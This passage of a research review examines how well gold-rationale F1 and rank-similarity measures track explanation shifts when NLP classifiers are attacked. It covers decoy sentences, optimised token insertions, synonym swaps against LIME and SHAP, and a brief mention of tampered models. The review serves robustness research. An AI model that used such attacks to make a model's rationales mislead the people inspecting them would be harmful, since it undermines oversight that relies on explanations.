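| SQuAD | Full text, human marks | 99.6 → 98.8 | 0.8 | 87.0 → 57.3 | 29.7 |
| Hotel | VIB | 23.5 → 22.6 | 0.9 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 34.7 |
| Hotel | SPECTRA | 19.5 → 18.3 | 1.2 | 94.5 → 51.3 | 43.2 |

Gold F1 fell in all ten rows, but the size of its fall was a poor guide to how much the task score fell. The two falls had a correlation of −0.84, so gold F1 tended to fall least where the task score fell most. This mainly reflects differences between the datasets, but even within FEVER, VIB had the largest fall in gold F1 and the smallest fall in accuracy.

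A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the rationale changed, but for the hotel reviews, other figures from Chen and colleagues give a fairly clear idea of what happened. VIB selected the decoy's adjective 98.5% of the time when it described a car as "dirty" or "clean", and 50% of the time when it used "old" or "new". On average, VIB selected 18.4% of the decoy, or about one word of a five-word sentence. That one word was apparently enough to overturn many predictions, because "dirty" is strong evidence in a review of a hotel's cleanliness if the predictor doesn't connect it to the car.

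One word has little effect on gold F1. VIB selects 15% of the tokens, or about 23 in a hotel review of average length. If a decoy word displaces one of the 23 at random, the displaced word is gold with probability a/r, and losing a gold word costs 2/(r + g), so the expected fall is:

2a / (r(r + g)) = F1 / r

With an F1 of 23.5 and 23 tokens, that is about 1 point, close to the reported 0.9. Comparing the rationales directly would also have shown little change, since 22 of the 23 tokens could have stayed the same. So the small change in gold F1 probably reflected a small change in the rationale. It would mislead only someone who took a stable rationale to mean a safe prediction.

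### Why the SQuAD scores hardly moved

The SQuAD gold scores, which range from 86 to 99, look much more like recall than F1. Recall here is the share of passages in which the model selected the answer sentence. Chen and colleagues set their models to select 70% of the sentences in each passage, and only the sentence with the answer counts as gold. In a five-sentence passage, a model would select three or four sentences, so its F1 could not exceed 0.50. The task scores also fit recall, because a model can rarely give the right answer without the sentence that contains it, and no rationale model's original task score is higher than its gold score.

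If the scores are recall, VIB still selected the answer sentence in about 85% of passages under attack. The predictor failed afterwards, when it received both that sentence and the decoy and presumably took its answer from the decoy. Recall can't detect this because it doesn't fall when a model selects a misleading sentence along with the right one.

Averaging over the two decoy positions also hides a large difference between them. VIB's task score on SQuAD fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the decoy was at the start, but only to 72.1 when it was at the end. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to favour certain positions in the passage.

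### Accuracy with and without the gold evidence

For FEVER, Chen and colleagues also report the accuracy in each of the four groups of texts described earlier, with the decoy at the start of the passage:

| Sentences selected | VIB: share of texts | VIB: accuracy | VIB with human marks: share of texts | VIB with human marks: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold, no decoy | 32% | 91.1 | 11% | 92.4 |
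| Gold and decoy | 34% | 83.3 | 77% | 85.5 |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7 | under 1% | 68.0 |
| Decoy, no gold | 22% | 73.6 | 12% | 74.1 |

VIB's accuracy was 13.4 points lower when it missed the gold evidence than when it selected it, among texts where it didn't select the decoy, and 9.7 points lower among texts where it did. Selecting the decoy was associated with a drop of 7.8 points if VIB also selected the gold evidence and 4.1 points if it didn't. Both errors matter, but missing the gold evidence seems to matter more. These differences don't isolate causal effects, because texts in which the model finds the evidence may also be easier to classify.

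VIB still predicted the right label for 77.7% of the texts where it selected neither, compared with 50.7% for always guessing the more common label. The predictor may have used valid evidence that annotators hadn't marked, or it may have guessed from the wording of the claim. Gold F1 counts both cases as failures.

### Changing the rationale but not the prediction

Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to change the rationale while keeping the prediction the same, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues wanted. They inserted the same 25 tokens into every text in a dataset. They chose these tokens by computer search, either to stop the model from selecting its original rationale or, in a second version of the attack, to make it select only the inserted tokens.

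The researchers attacked five models in 200 tests, one for each combination of model, dataset (five), encoder (BERT or GRU), training (with or without human marks) and version of the attack (two). The models were VIB, SPECTRA, RNP, which is the basic selector–predictor design, and two variants of RNP called FR and DR. The researchers considered predictions generally consistent if accuracy changed by no more than 5%.

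The rationales often became useless to a reader. In 57.0% of the affected samples for RNP on the beer data, the model tended to select commas, full stops and other meaningless tokens. In 48.1% of the affected samples for DR on the same data, the rationale was about something other than the beer's appearance. Gold F1 can't distinguish these failures, since a comma and a phrase about the smell both count as non-gold tokens.

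Tokens found for one model also disturbed others, though somewhat less, so the weakness is not entirely specific to one trained model. The second model selected fewer of these tokens, probably because the search had not used that model's gradients.

### The same model under both attacks

The most direct evidence on gold F1 comes from the comparison mentioned earlier, in which Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked SPECTRA on the beer data with both hand-written sentences and their own optimised insertions:

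| | Hand-written sentences | Optimised insertions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 91.07 → 76.92 | 91.67 → 91.13 |
| Gold F1 | 38.30 → 37.04 | 38.56 → 26.94 |
| Printed drop in gold F1 | 3.95 | 11.62 |
| Inserted tokens selected | 14.91% | 51.13% |
| Original rationale kept | 83.29% | 58.48% |
| Gold tokens in the original rationale kept | 90.74% | 83.08% |

The optimised insertions made the model drop more of its rationale and also lowered gold F1 further, so ranking the two attacks by gold F1 gives the right order. It is less clear whether gold F1 also reflects the sizes of the two effects, because one of the printed numbers must be wrong. The hand-written sentences lowered gold F1 from 38.30 to 37.04, a drop of 1.26, but the printed drop is 3.95. Averaging over several runs can't explain the mismatch, since the difference between two averages is the same as the average difference.

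The conclusion depends on which of these numbers are right. SPECTRA lost 16.7% of its rationale under the hand-written sentences and 41.5% under the optimised insertions, about 2.5 times as much. If the two scores are right, gold F1 fell about 9 times as far under the optimised insertions and badly understated the smaller shift, falling by little more than a point when the model dropped a sixth of its rationale. If the printed drop of 3.95 is right and one of the scores is a misprint, gold F1 fell 2.9 times as far under the optimised insertions, roughly in line with the rationale losses. The two scores seem the safer choice, but only the original results could settle it.

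The last row of the table helps explain how a sixth of a rationale can disappear with so little effect on gold F1. SPECTRA kept a larger share of its gold tokens than of its rationale as a whole, so most of the lost tokens were non-gold ones. A rough reconstruction for an average beer review shows the scale. Suppose SPECTRA originally selected 26 tokens, as many as the annotators marked, and treat the published scores as IoU, in line with the printed formula:

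| Tokens | Hand-written sentences | Optimised insertions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold, kept | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Gold, lost | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Non-gold, kept | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Non-gold, lost | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Inserted, selected | under 1 | 12.8 |

Non-gold tokens make up about 70% of the tokens lost under the hand-written sentences and nearly 80% under the optimised insertions. If the published scores are true F1 scores instead, the original rationale contained fewer gold tokens and both percentages are higher.

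Gold F1 rises slightly when a rationale loses a non-gold token, because the rationale gets shorter without losing any gold evidence. In the reconstruction, SPECTRA's loss of 11 tokens under the optimised insertions would on its own have raised its score from 0.39 to 0.41. Adding the 12.8 inserted tokens then lowers the score to 0.29, and a few newly selected tokens from the original text would account for the rest of the fall to 0.27. The sequence is similar with true F1 scores: 0.39, 0.40 and 0.31.

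Most of the fall in gold F1 therefore seems to have come from the model selecting inserted tokens, which don't count towards a rationale shift. Gold F1 ranked the attacks correctly at least partly because the model also selected more of the inserted tokens in the attacks that displaced more of the rationale. If an attack had displaced the rationale without the model selecting any inserted tokens, the score could have stayed almost unchanged.

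This is thin evidence either way. It covers one model, one dataset and two attacks, and a score unrelated to rationale shift would still rank two attacks correctly half the time. The two original accuracies also differ slightly, which suggests that the comparison didn't use exactly the same trained models. Zhang and colleagues (2024) define both gold F1 and Rationale Shift F1 for all their experiments, so they could have calculated the correlation between the two across the 200 tests, but they don't report it. Chen and colleagues don't report one either, and they had no before-and-after measure to compare with gold F1.

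### Does training on human marks help?

If gold F1 were a good sign of robustness, training a model on human marks should make it more robust, since this training usually raises gold F1. On MultiRC, Chen and colleagues found the opposite:

| MultiRC | VIB | VIB with human marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold F1 before the attack | 15.8 | 36.1 |
| Attack capture rate | 35.8 | 58.7 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 65.4 | 68.7 |
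| Accuracy under attack | 63.6 | 63.7 |

Training on human marks more than doubled gold F1, but the model also selected the decoy much more often, and its advantage in accuracy disappeared under attack. The model selected the same amount of text with and without this training, so longer rationales can't explain why it selected the decoy more often. On FEVER, this training increased the share of texts in which VIB selected gold evidence from 66% to 88%, and the share in which it selected the decoy from 56% to 88%.

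On MultiRC, the model trained on human marks had a gold F1 of 22.7 under attack, still well above the other version's score without any attack. But the attack had lowered its score by 13.4 points, more than a third. A researcher could call it the better model based on its score under attack, or the more fragile one based on the drop.

Chen and colleagues warn that models may overfit to human marks. Word overlap is a likely mechanism. The marked evidence in these datasets tends to share words with the claim or question, and so does the decoy, which the researchers made by rewording that claim or question. A model that has learned to look for sentences with this overlap will tend to pick both.

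They also write that VIB and SPECTRA had higher gold F1 than the full-text classifier trained on human marks, and connect this with the two models' greater robustness. Their results contradict the claim about gold F1. On FEVER, the full-text classifier scored 51.5, against 36.9 for VIB and 26.9 for SPECTRA, and on SQuAD it scored highest of all the models. It also lost more accuracy on FEVER than any rationale model, so if these results show any link between high gold F1 and robustness, it is negative.

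Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) also found high capture rates with a similar attack in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*. Their BERT model trained only on human marks selected 87.5% of the inserted tokens and 8.2% of the other tokens on MultiRC. On FEVER, it selected 66.7% and 17.8%. A model built on RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, similarly selected 92.4% of the inserted tokens on MultiRC and 60.0% on FEVER.

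Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise report that human marks didn't protect rationales from their attack. Models trained on these marks selected more meaningless and inserted tokens and dropped gold tokens they had selected before. These models also had a wider gap between the share of gold tokens kept and the share of the whole rationale kept, so more of the shift was among non-gold tokens, where gold F1 is least likely to detect it.

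Under attack, BERT models generally had larger absolute drops in gold F1 than GRU models but smaller relative drops, because they started from higher scores. Whether BERT looks more robust than GRU therefore depends on which drop is used.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews earlier studies of training with human marks and also finds mixed results. Some studies report better performance, including on unfamiliar data, while others report little or no improvement.

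### Does training on attacked texts help?

Training a model to ignore irrelevant text worked much better against decoys. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the model for selecting them. On FEVER, this had the following effects under attack:

| | VIB | VIB with extra training | VIB with human marks | VIB with human marks and extra training |
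| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texts with gold evidence selected | 66% | 71% | 88% | 89% |
| Texts with the decoy selected | 56% | 9% | 88% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 82.6 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 86.1 |

Although the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the claims, the models learned to ignore decoys written to resemble the claims. For the version trained on human marks, accuracy under attack rose by 4.7 points, while the share of texts with gold evidence rose by only 1 point. The improvement came almost entirely from ignoring the decoy. The capture rate measures this directly, whereas gold F1 would reflect it only through precision.

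In a more extreme example, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added attacked texts to the training data and taught one model to select everything except the inserted tokens. On MultiRC, the BERT version selected 1.4% of the inserted tokens and 98.4% of the original tokens, so its rationale was almost the whole original text. On FEVER, its accuracy was 87.1 on ordinary texts and 87.7 under attack, while the accuracy of the model trained only on human marks fell from 88.0 to 76.7.

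This model's rationale is about as stable as a rationale can be, but its gold F1 would be low. Annotators marked an average of 52 of the 336 tokens in a MultiRC text, so selecting nearly every token gives an F1 of about 0.27. The low score would be correct in the sense that a reader would learn almost nothing from such a rationale, but it would be badly wrong as a measure of robustness.

Training the model to select the human-marked tokens in attacked texts gave shorter rationales and similar protection in most cases. The BERT version selected 9.5% of the inserted tokens on MultiRC and 0.5% on FEVER, but the RoBERTa version still selected 32.1% on MultiRC. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that human marks add only a limited benefit once a model has learned from attacked examples.

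Protecting a model's predictions from attack doesn't necessarily protect its rationales. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, Li, Hu and colleagues trained a model on evidence marked by people and on texts in which they had changed names, places and numbers outside that evidence. They also added small disturbances to the words' numerical representations. The share of strong attacks that changed the prediction fell from 96% to 27%. The model also extracted rationales more accurately than earlier models, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that robust models give better rationales.

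Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained RNP on the altered texts from that study and then attacked its rationales. The extra training did not significantly improve explanation robustness, and the GRU version became more vulnerable on film reviews. Li and colleagues had protected predictions against changed words and reported more accurate rationales. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues used a different model and inserted tokens designed to disturb the rationale. Their finding also relies partly on the relative drop in gold F1, so it has the weaknesses of that measure.

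Li and colleagues also give an example of the reverse problem, in which a small edit to a film review flipped a BERT classifier's prediction from positive to negative but left the rationale unchanged. Both gold F1 and a direct comparison would show no change, although the same words now supposedly support the opposite label.

### What later studies compare

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how closely gold F1 tracks changes in the rationale. The nearest comparison is in *ICE* (2026), which tested whether rationales that agree with human marks are also more faithful. It used the e-SNLI sentence pairs, three language models (GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B) and two ways of scoring words, one based on attention and the other on gradients. The six correlations between IoU and faithfulness ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, each calculated from 351 to 493 texts. Samples of this size would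 probably have revealed a correlation of 0.15 or more, so any link in these tests was weak.

Other recent work also finds that an explanation's agreement with people does not always improve along with its other qualities. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three types of highlighted explanation. The type that highlights interactions between spans of text did best on most properties, but it showed a trade-off between agreement with human marks and comprehensiveness, one aspect of faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied image classifiers and found that training methods that made predictions more robust did not consistently make explanations more plausible. This was partly because the researchers chose the models for their accuracy, and other settings might have produced more plausible explanations.

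In the tampered models of Kong and colleagues, gold F1 on ordinary texts generally stayed close to that of clean models.

None of these studies compares how much a model's rationales change under attack with how much their gold F1 changes. This comparison wouldn't need new annotations or a new attack. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues (2024) both released their code, so another team could rerun the attacks, record both changes for every text and calculate the correlation.

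## How should two ranked lists of important words be compared?

LIME and SHAP give every word a score, so an edit can change the order of the important words without changing which words they are. Comparing two masks would miss this because a mask only records which words were selected. Comparing two ranked lists detects the change in order and needs no gold rationale, but the researcher has to decide how much each kind of change should count.

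Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give an example from a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from a patient's description. The patient reports heartburn, choking when eating, stomach pain and vomiting. An attack replaces "vomit" with "puked" and one of three uses of "lot" with "lots". These are LIME's top six words before and after:

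| Rank | Before | Weight | After | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | heartburn | 1.77 | heartburn | 2.16 |
| 2 | eat | 0.59 | choking | 0.35 |
| 3 | vomit | 0.35 | puked | 0.34 |
| 4 | choking | 0.26 | eat | 0.33 |
| 5 | feel | 0.17 | like | 0.11 |
| 6 | lot | 0.15 | pain | 0.09 |

Three words are in both lists. The attack removed "vomit" from the text, so it could not stay in the top six, but "feel" and "lot" dropped out even though they are still in the text.

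### Four measures on one example

The Jaccard index, also called IoU, treats the top k words of each list as a set, so their order within the top k has no effect. Here, three of the nine distinct words appear in both lists, so the score is 0.33. The score depends heavily on k. It would be 1.00 for the top word alone, 0.20 for the top three and 0.60 for the top four.

Kendall's tau distance normally counts the pairs of words that two lists put in opposite orders. Among the three shared words, only "eat" and "choking" have swapped, so two of the three pairs agree and the similarity is 0.67. Burger and colleagues print a different formula under this name, which counts the positions where the lists have different words. Only "heartburn" is in the same position, so the similarity is 1/6, or 0.17. The two versions can differ even more. If the last of six words moves to the top and the others each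 move down one place, every position has a new word and the printed formula gives 0, although 10 of the 15 pairs are still in the same order.

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. "Eat" fell two places and "choking" rose two, for a total of 4. The largest possible total for two orderings of the same six words is 18, so the similarity is 1 − 4/18, or 0.78. This calculation counts no distance for the three missing words. Burger and colleagues suggest a penalty of half the list length for each missing word, which adds 9 to the total and lowers the similarity to 0.28. They consider the penalty optional because few words usually go missing, but in a list this short it adds more distance than the rank changes do.

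Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives the most weight to the top of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010) for lists such as search results, which are often incomplete and need not contain the same items. It computes the overlap at every depth d, meaning the share of the top d words that the lists have in common, and takes a weighted average:

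RBO = (1 − p) × [overlap at 1 + p × overlap at 2 + p² × overlap at 3 + …]

The researcher chooses p, between 0 and 1, and a lower value puts more weight on the top of the list. In the example, the overlaps are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 1/2. With p = 0.5, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the six terms add up to 0.74. A little weight is left over for depths beyond the end of the list. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) assigns it to the final overlap, which raises the score to 0.75. The formula printed in 2025 omits this term. The omission hardly matters at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9 two identical six-word lists would score only 0.47.

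| Measure | Top six words | Score printed by Burger and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Kendall, position version | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Footrule, with penalty | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The printed scores apparently cover the full lists, which continue past the sixth word. Burger and colleagues also use versions of the first three measures that weight each word by its original LIME score. "Heartburn" has 54% of the weight of the top six words, and it stayed first, so the weighted Jaccard index is 0.90. Depending on the measure, the explanations before and after the two-word edit are between 10% and 90% similar.

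### The same threshold, very different success rates

Burger, Walter and Le tested how much this choice affects conclusions about LIME. They attacked explanations of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two datasets: symptom descriptions averaging 29 words and tweets labelled for gender bias, averaging 11. The attack swaps words for near neighbours, keeps the predicted label, and stops once the similarity of the explanations falls below a threshold. With nine measures, four thresholds and batches of 50 texts, this came to 1,800 attacks per dataset. The 2025 paper reports the same success rates, some of which are below:

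| Measure | Symptoms, 30% threshold | Symptoms, 50% threshold | Symptoms, 60% threshold | Tweets, 50% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall, position version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard | 6% | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Footrule | 18% | 92% | 100% | 83% |
| Kendall, weighted | 42% | 72% | 84% | 74% |
| Footrule, weighted | 4% | 60% | 94% | 43% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 6% | 24% | 24% | 40% |
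| RBO, p = 0.7 | 2% | 20% | 30% | 29% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0% | 8% | 28% | 7% |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0% | 2% | 14% | 0% |

On the symptom data at the 50% threshold, LIME would look almost always unstable under the Jaccard index and almost never unstable under the weighted Jaccard index. Burger and colleagues consider the Kendall measure useless here because LIME's own noise is enough to trigger it, and they judge RBO a good compromise. That seems reasonable, but a high success rate doesn't by itself show that a measure is too sensitive, because the explanations may really have changed.

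The thresholds also mean different things for different measures. A Jaccard index of 0.50 requires a third of the words in the new list to be new. For RBO with p = 0.5, everything depends on the top word. If it stays the same, the overlap at depth d is at least 1/d, so the score is at least:

1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

If the top word changes, the first term is 0 and the other weights add up to only 0.50. No score can fall between 0.50 and 0.69, so raising the threshold from 50% to 60% didn't change the success rate on either dataset. At these thresholds, RBO with p = 0.5 measures only whether the most important word changed.

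The measures also differ in how many edits a successful attack needs. At the 50% threshold on the symptom data, successful attacks changed 4% of the words (about one per text) under the Kendall measure and 17% (about five) under the Jaccard index. More edits make the text worse. In one description of headaches, reaching the 30% threshold turned "pain relievers" into "agony relievers" and "having headaches" into "assuming headaches". When a text has been altered like this, a change in its explanation is weak evidence that LIME is unstable.

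A low success rate might only mean that the search was weak. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) replaced the original search, which takes the best swap at each step, with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates several candidate texts. On 20 symptom descriptions, the success rate for RBO with p = 0.5 at the 50% threshold rose from 22% to 50%. Under the Jaccard index, the rate was already 100% with the original search and fell to 95%.

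### Credit for synonyms

Replacing "vomit" with "puked" costs a full word under all of these measures, although a reader would consider it the same reason. Burger and colleagues (2025) therefore give partial credit for synonyms, in three steps:

1. Pair each replaced word with its replacement, here "vomit" with "puked".
2. Score the pair from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They represent each word as a vector of 25 numbers, learned from tweets, and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
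3. Count the pair as a partial match of that size.

If "vomit" and "puked" counted as a 0.8 match, an invented figure, the Jaccard index for the top six words would rise from 3/9 to 3.8/9, or 0.42. The position version of Kendall would rise from 0.17 to 0.30, and RBO with p = 0.5 would rise from 0.75 to 0.80.

Burger and colleagues then rescored the attacks that had succeeded under the ordinary measures. These are the success rates at the 50% threshold:

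| Measure | Symptoms | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard | 98% → 8% | 88% → 0% |
| Footrule | 92% → 0% | 83% → 2% |
| Kendall, position version | 100% → 96% | 100% → 86% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% → 24% | 40% → 40% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% → 0% | 7% → 0% |

They conclude that the ordinary Jaccard index and footrule greatly exaggerate LIME's instability. The fall from 98% to 8% probably overstates how much they exaggerate it, because the search stopped as soon as an attack passed the threshold, so most attacks passed it only narrowly. In the 2024 results, the median Jaccard index of the successful attacks was 0.48. If two lists have 25 different words between them, one synonym pair with a score of 0.8 adds 0.03, enough to turn such a success into a failure. A search guided by the synonym-weighted measure might have continued and found more changes.

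The footrule may have fallen to zero partly because its formula divides the distance between a word and its replacement by their synonym score. "Vomit" and "puked" both rank third, so their distance is 0, as it would be for even a very poor synonym in third place. The synonym-weighted Jaccard index, by contrast, penalizes even perfect synonyms. It still counts a word and its replacement as two words in the denominator, so replacing every word with a perfect synonym would give a score of only 0.50.

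RBO with p = 0.5 doesn't change at this threshold because the attack's success under it depends on a new word taking first place. The attack avoids replacing the top words, so the new top word is usually a different word from the same text and gets no synonym credit.

Word vectors are also only a rough guide to meaning. Burger and colleagues note that theirs don't separate the senses of a word, and that even "good" and "frog" would probably get some credit for similarity. In a more worrying example from Burger and Walter, an attack changed the location of a patient's rash from "knees" to "hips". The two words are close neighbours in the vector space but describe different symptoms. Because the attack picks replacements from near neighbours, they will tend to score as good synonyms even when they aren't.

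A different objection is that swapping a word can seem trivial to a reader but still matter to the model. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that a changed explanation may correctly reflect a change in the model's reasoning. They tested this on film-review sentences with an extractive model, which selected about 20% of the words and shows directly which words the predictor received. The attack searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection the most while keeping the label the same.

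Ju and colleagues counted synonyms as identical, so the swaps themselves did not lower the F1. The F1 between the old and new selections was still only 0.32 when the attack could change 10% of the words, and 31.8% of the sentences had no selected word in common. When the attack could change 20%, F1 fell to 0.18 and the share of sentences with no overlap rose to 50.5%. Two random selections of 20% of the words would have an average F1 of about 0.20, so 0.18 is no better than chance.

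These are worst cases, since the attack searched for them, but they show that the same label can come with very different evidence. Synonym credit corrects for the replaced word in the list, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the list changed because of the explainer or the model.

### How much change is noise?

A change in an explanation is only evidence of a shift if it exceeds LIME's own noise. To measure that noise, Burger and colleagues (2023) included a control in which they left the text alone, and compared it with random word swaps and with their own optimised attack. For BERT, these are the shares of LIME's top words that dropped out of the top group:

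| Dataset | Top words compared | No edit | Random swaps | Optimised attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 5 | 17% | 20% | 28% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| Tweets | 2 | 13% | 25% | 29% |

On the film reviews and the symptom data, more than half of the attack's apparent effect would have occurred without it. On the symptom data, one of the comparison attacks moved the top words by fewer places than the control, which left the text unchanged, for all three classifiers that Burger and colleagues tested. Without the control, that attack's results would have looked like evidence of instability.

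Rerunning LIME once on the unedited text may still be too lenient a control. The search runs LIME on many candidate edits and keeps the one with the lowest similarity, so it favors edits whose scores were lowered by chance. Suppose the similarity score for an unedited text has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold on any one run. Over 100 independent runs, the chance that at least one score falls below it is 99.4%. A fairer control would run LIME on the unedited text as many times as the search runs it and keep the lowest similarity.

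Burger, Walter and Le stopped at a threshold of 60% because thresholds near 70% approach LIME's own variation on some datasets. But they used the same four thresholds for all nine measures, and noise that barely affects RBO scores can greatly change scores on the position version of Kendall. Setting a separate threshold for each measure, based on reruns of unedited texts, would make the success rates much easier to compare.

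SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision when it is run again. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it repeatedly on models that use tables of data, such as loan applications. For one rejected applicant, the model and decision stayed the same, but the main reasons in the first run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in the second they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

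Hwang and colleagues judged whether such differences were large by comparing them with the differences between randomly generated explanations. The result again depended heavily on the measure. Virtually no pair of runs differed by more than this random reference when measured by the straight-line distance between their scores. When measured by the Jaccard index of the top three features, 10% to 65% of pairs exceeded it on one credit dataset, depending on the model and the sampling method. In one test on that dataset, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. Features with nearly equal scores easily swap places. Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions to make explanations easier to compare, but Hwang and colleagues found large differences in rank for high-confidence predictions too.

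*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that two sets of SHAP scores can be very close in mean squared error and still rank the words quite differently. The rankings were also less stable for longer texts, and the decline was clear by a length of 20 tokens.

Rankings can also hide changes in scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical data, such as ages, into ranges. SHAP's scores moved by up to 59 times the explainer's own noise, but the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979 and the top three features stayed the same. Grouping therefore didn't change which factors appeared to matter most, but it did change how much a person's age appeared to count. It makes sense to report changes in both scores and ranks, each with its own noise level.

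### Comparing texts that share a label

Sakib and colleagues avoid ranks altogether with their Explanation Stability Score. It takes pairs of texts with the same label, computes the cosine similarity of their SHAP scores, and averages over the pairs. A score of 1 would mean that SHAP gave all the texts the same pattern of scores. They computed it for film reviews, then again after replacing words with dictionary synonyms, with a 20% chance of replacement for each word. These are the results on the test data:

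| Model | Dataset | Original texts | Paraphrased texts | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | SST-2 (sentences) | 0.110 | 0.095 | 14% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 (sentences) | 0.200 | 0.179 | 10% |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 (sentences) | 0.006 | 0.005 | 23% |
| BERT | IMDB (full reviews) | 0.149 | 0.134 | 10% |
| RoBERTa | IMDB (full reviews) | 0.189 | 0.170 | 10% |
| DistilBERT | IMDB (full reviews) | 0.012 | 0.010 | 15% |

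Paraphrasing lowered every score, and the drop for BERT on SST-2 was statistically significant (p = 0.021). Sakib and colleagues also conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrasing. DistilBERT's scores fell the least in absolute terms, but they were so close to zero that they had little room to fall, and they fell the most in relative terms.

These numbers are hard to interpret because Sakib and colleagues don't explain how they match the scores of two different texts. SHAP gives one score per token, and two reviews have different tokens and usually different lengths. If the researchers match scores by position, they compare the third word of one review with the third word of another, which is arbitrary. If they match by vocabulary, only words that appear in both reviews can contribute. Paraphrasing replaces some of the shared words, so it would then lower the comparison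 score even if SHAP gave every remaining word the same score as before.

It is also unclear why two texts with the same label should have similar explanations. One reviewer may dislike a film because the acting is wooden, another because it is an hour too long. A good explainer would highlight different words in the two reviews, and this alone may explain the low scores in the table. A model that always relied on the first word of a review could score much higher if the texts were matched by position.

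The score compares the original texts with one another and the paraphrased texts with one another, but never a text with its own paraphrase. This is its largest problem for measuring shifts. Suppose SHAP gives all the weight to the first word in every original text and to the second word in every paraphrased text. If words are matched by position, the score would be 1 for both sets, even though every explanation had changed completely. Comparing each text with its own paraphrase would reveal the change. It would also be easier than comparing different texts, because replacing single words with synonyms leaves the rest of the text in the same order.

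## How is stability measured for large language models and for explanations in prose?

Companies that offer large language models over the internet usually let customers send and receive text, but not inspect gradients or attention weights. Unlike BERT, these models can mark the words that support their answer or explain it in sentences. Researchers can score marked words against a gold rationale in the usual way, but a prose explanation isn't a selection from the input, so token F1 has no fixed set of tokens to count.

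### Removing one word at a time

One-word removal works on any model that returns label probabilities. Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare BERT and RoBERTa with four large language models from the Qwen and Llama families. The flip rate is the share of edited texts in which the word with the highest importance score changes. Top-5 overlap is the Jaccard index of the five most important words before and after the edit.

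One study used 200 texts each from SST-2, IMDB and AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. The researchers edited the texts in six ways: swapping letters, deleting letters, deleting words, reordering words, replacing words, and translating the text into German and back. With three strengths of each edit and six models, this came to 64,800 cases.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate, label unchanged | Top-5 overlap |
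| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the two BERT-type models and 0.125 for the four larger ones, and the gap remained when the label stayed the same. The difference in top-5 overlap was smaller. Keeping four of the five top words gives an overlap of 0.67, and keeping three gives 0.43, so BERT typically kept between three and four. Many of its flips may be swaps between two words with nearly equal scores.

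Some flips are unavoidable because deleting the top word puts a new one in first place. Zhang and colleagues deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so they would have deleted the top word about 12% of the time. Under word deletion, the flip rate was 0.834 for the BERT-type models and 0.198 for the larger ones. Among texts that kept their top word, the rates would be about 0.81 and 0.09, so excluding forced flips would widen the gap between the two groups.

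A more serious problem is that the printed formula compares the positions of the top words, not the words themselves. Deleting the first word of the beer review would move "huge" from the fifth position in the text to the fourth, and the formula would count a flip even if "huge" stayed the top word. Some results are consistent with comparing positions. Reordering words gave the BERT-type models a flip rate of 0.692, while synonyms, which mostly leave positions unchanged, gave about 0.03. But translation into German and back also gave about 0.03, and it should move words too. Comparing words doesn't fit the results well either, since replacing 5% to 20% of the words should change the top word more than 3% of the time, unless few words had a usable synonym. The code would show which comparison was used.

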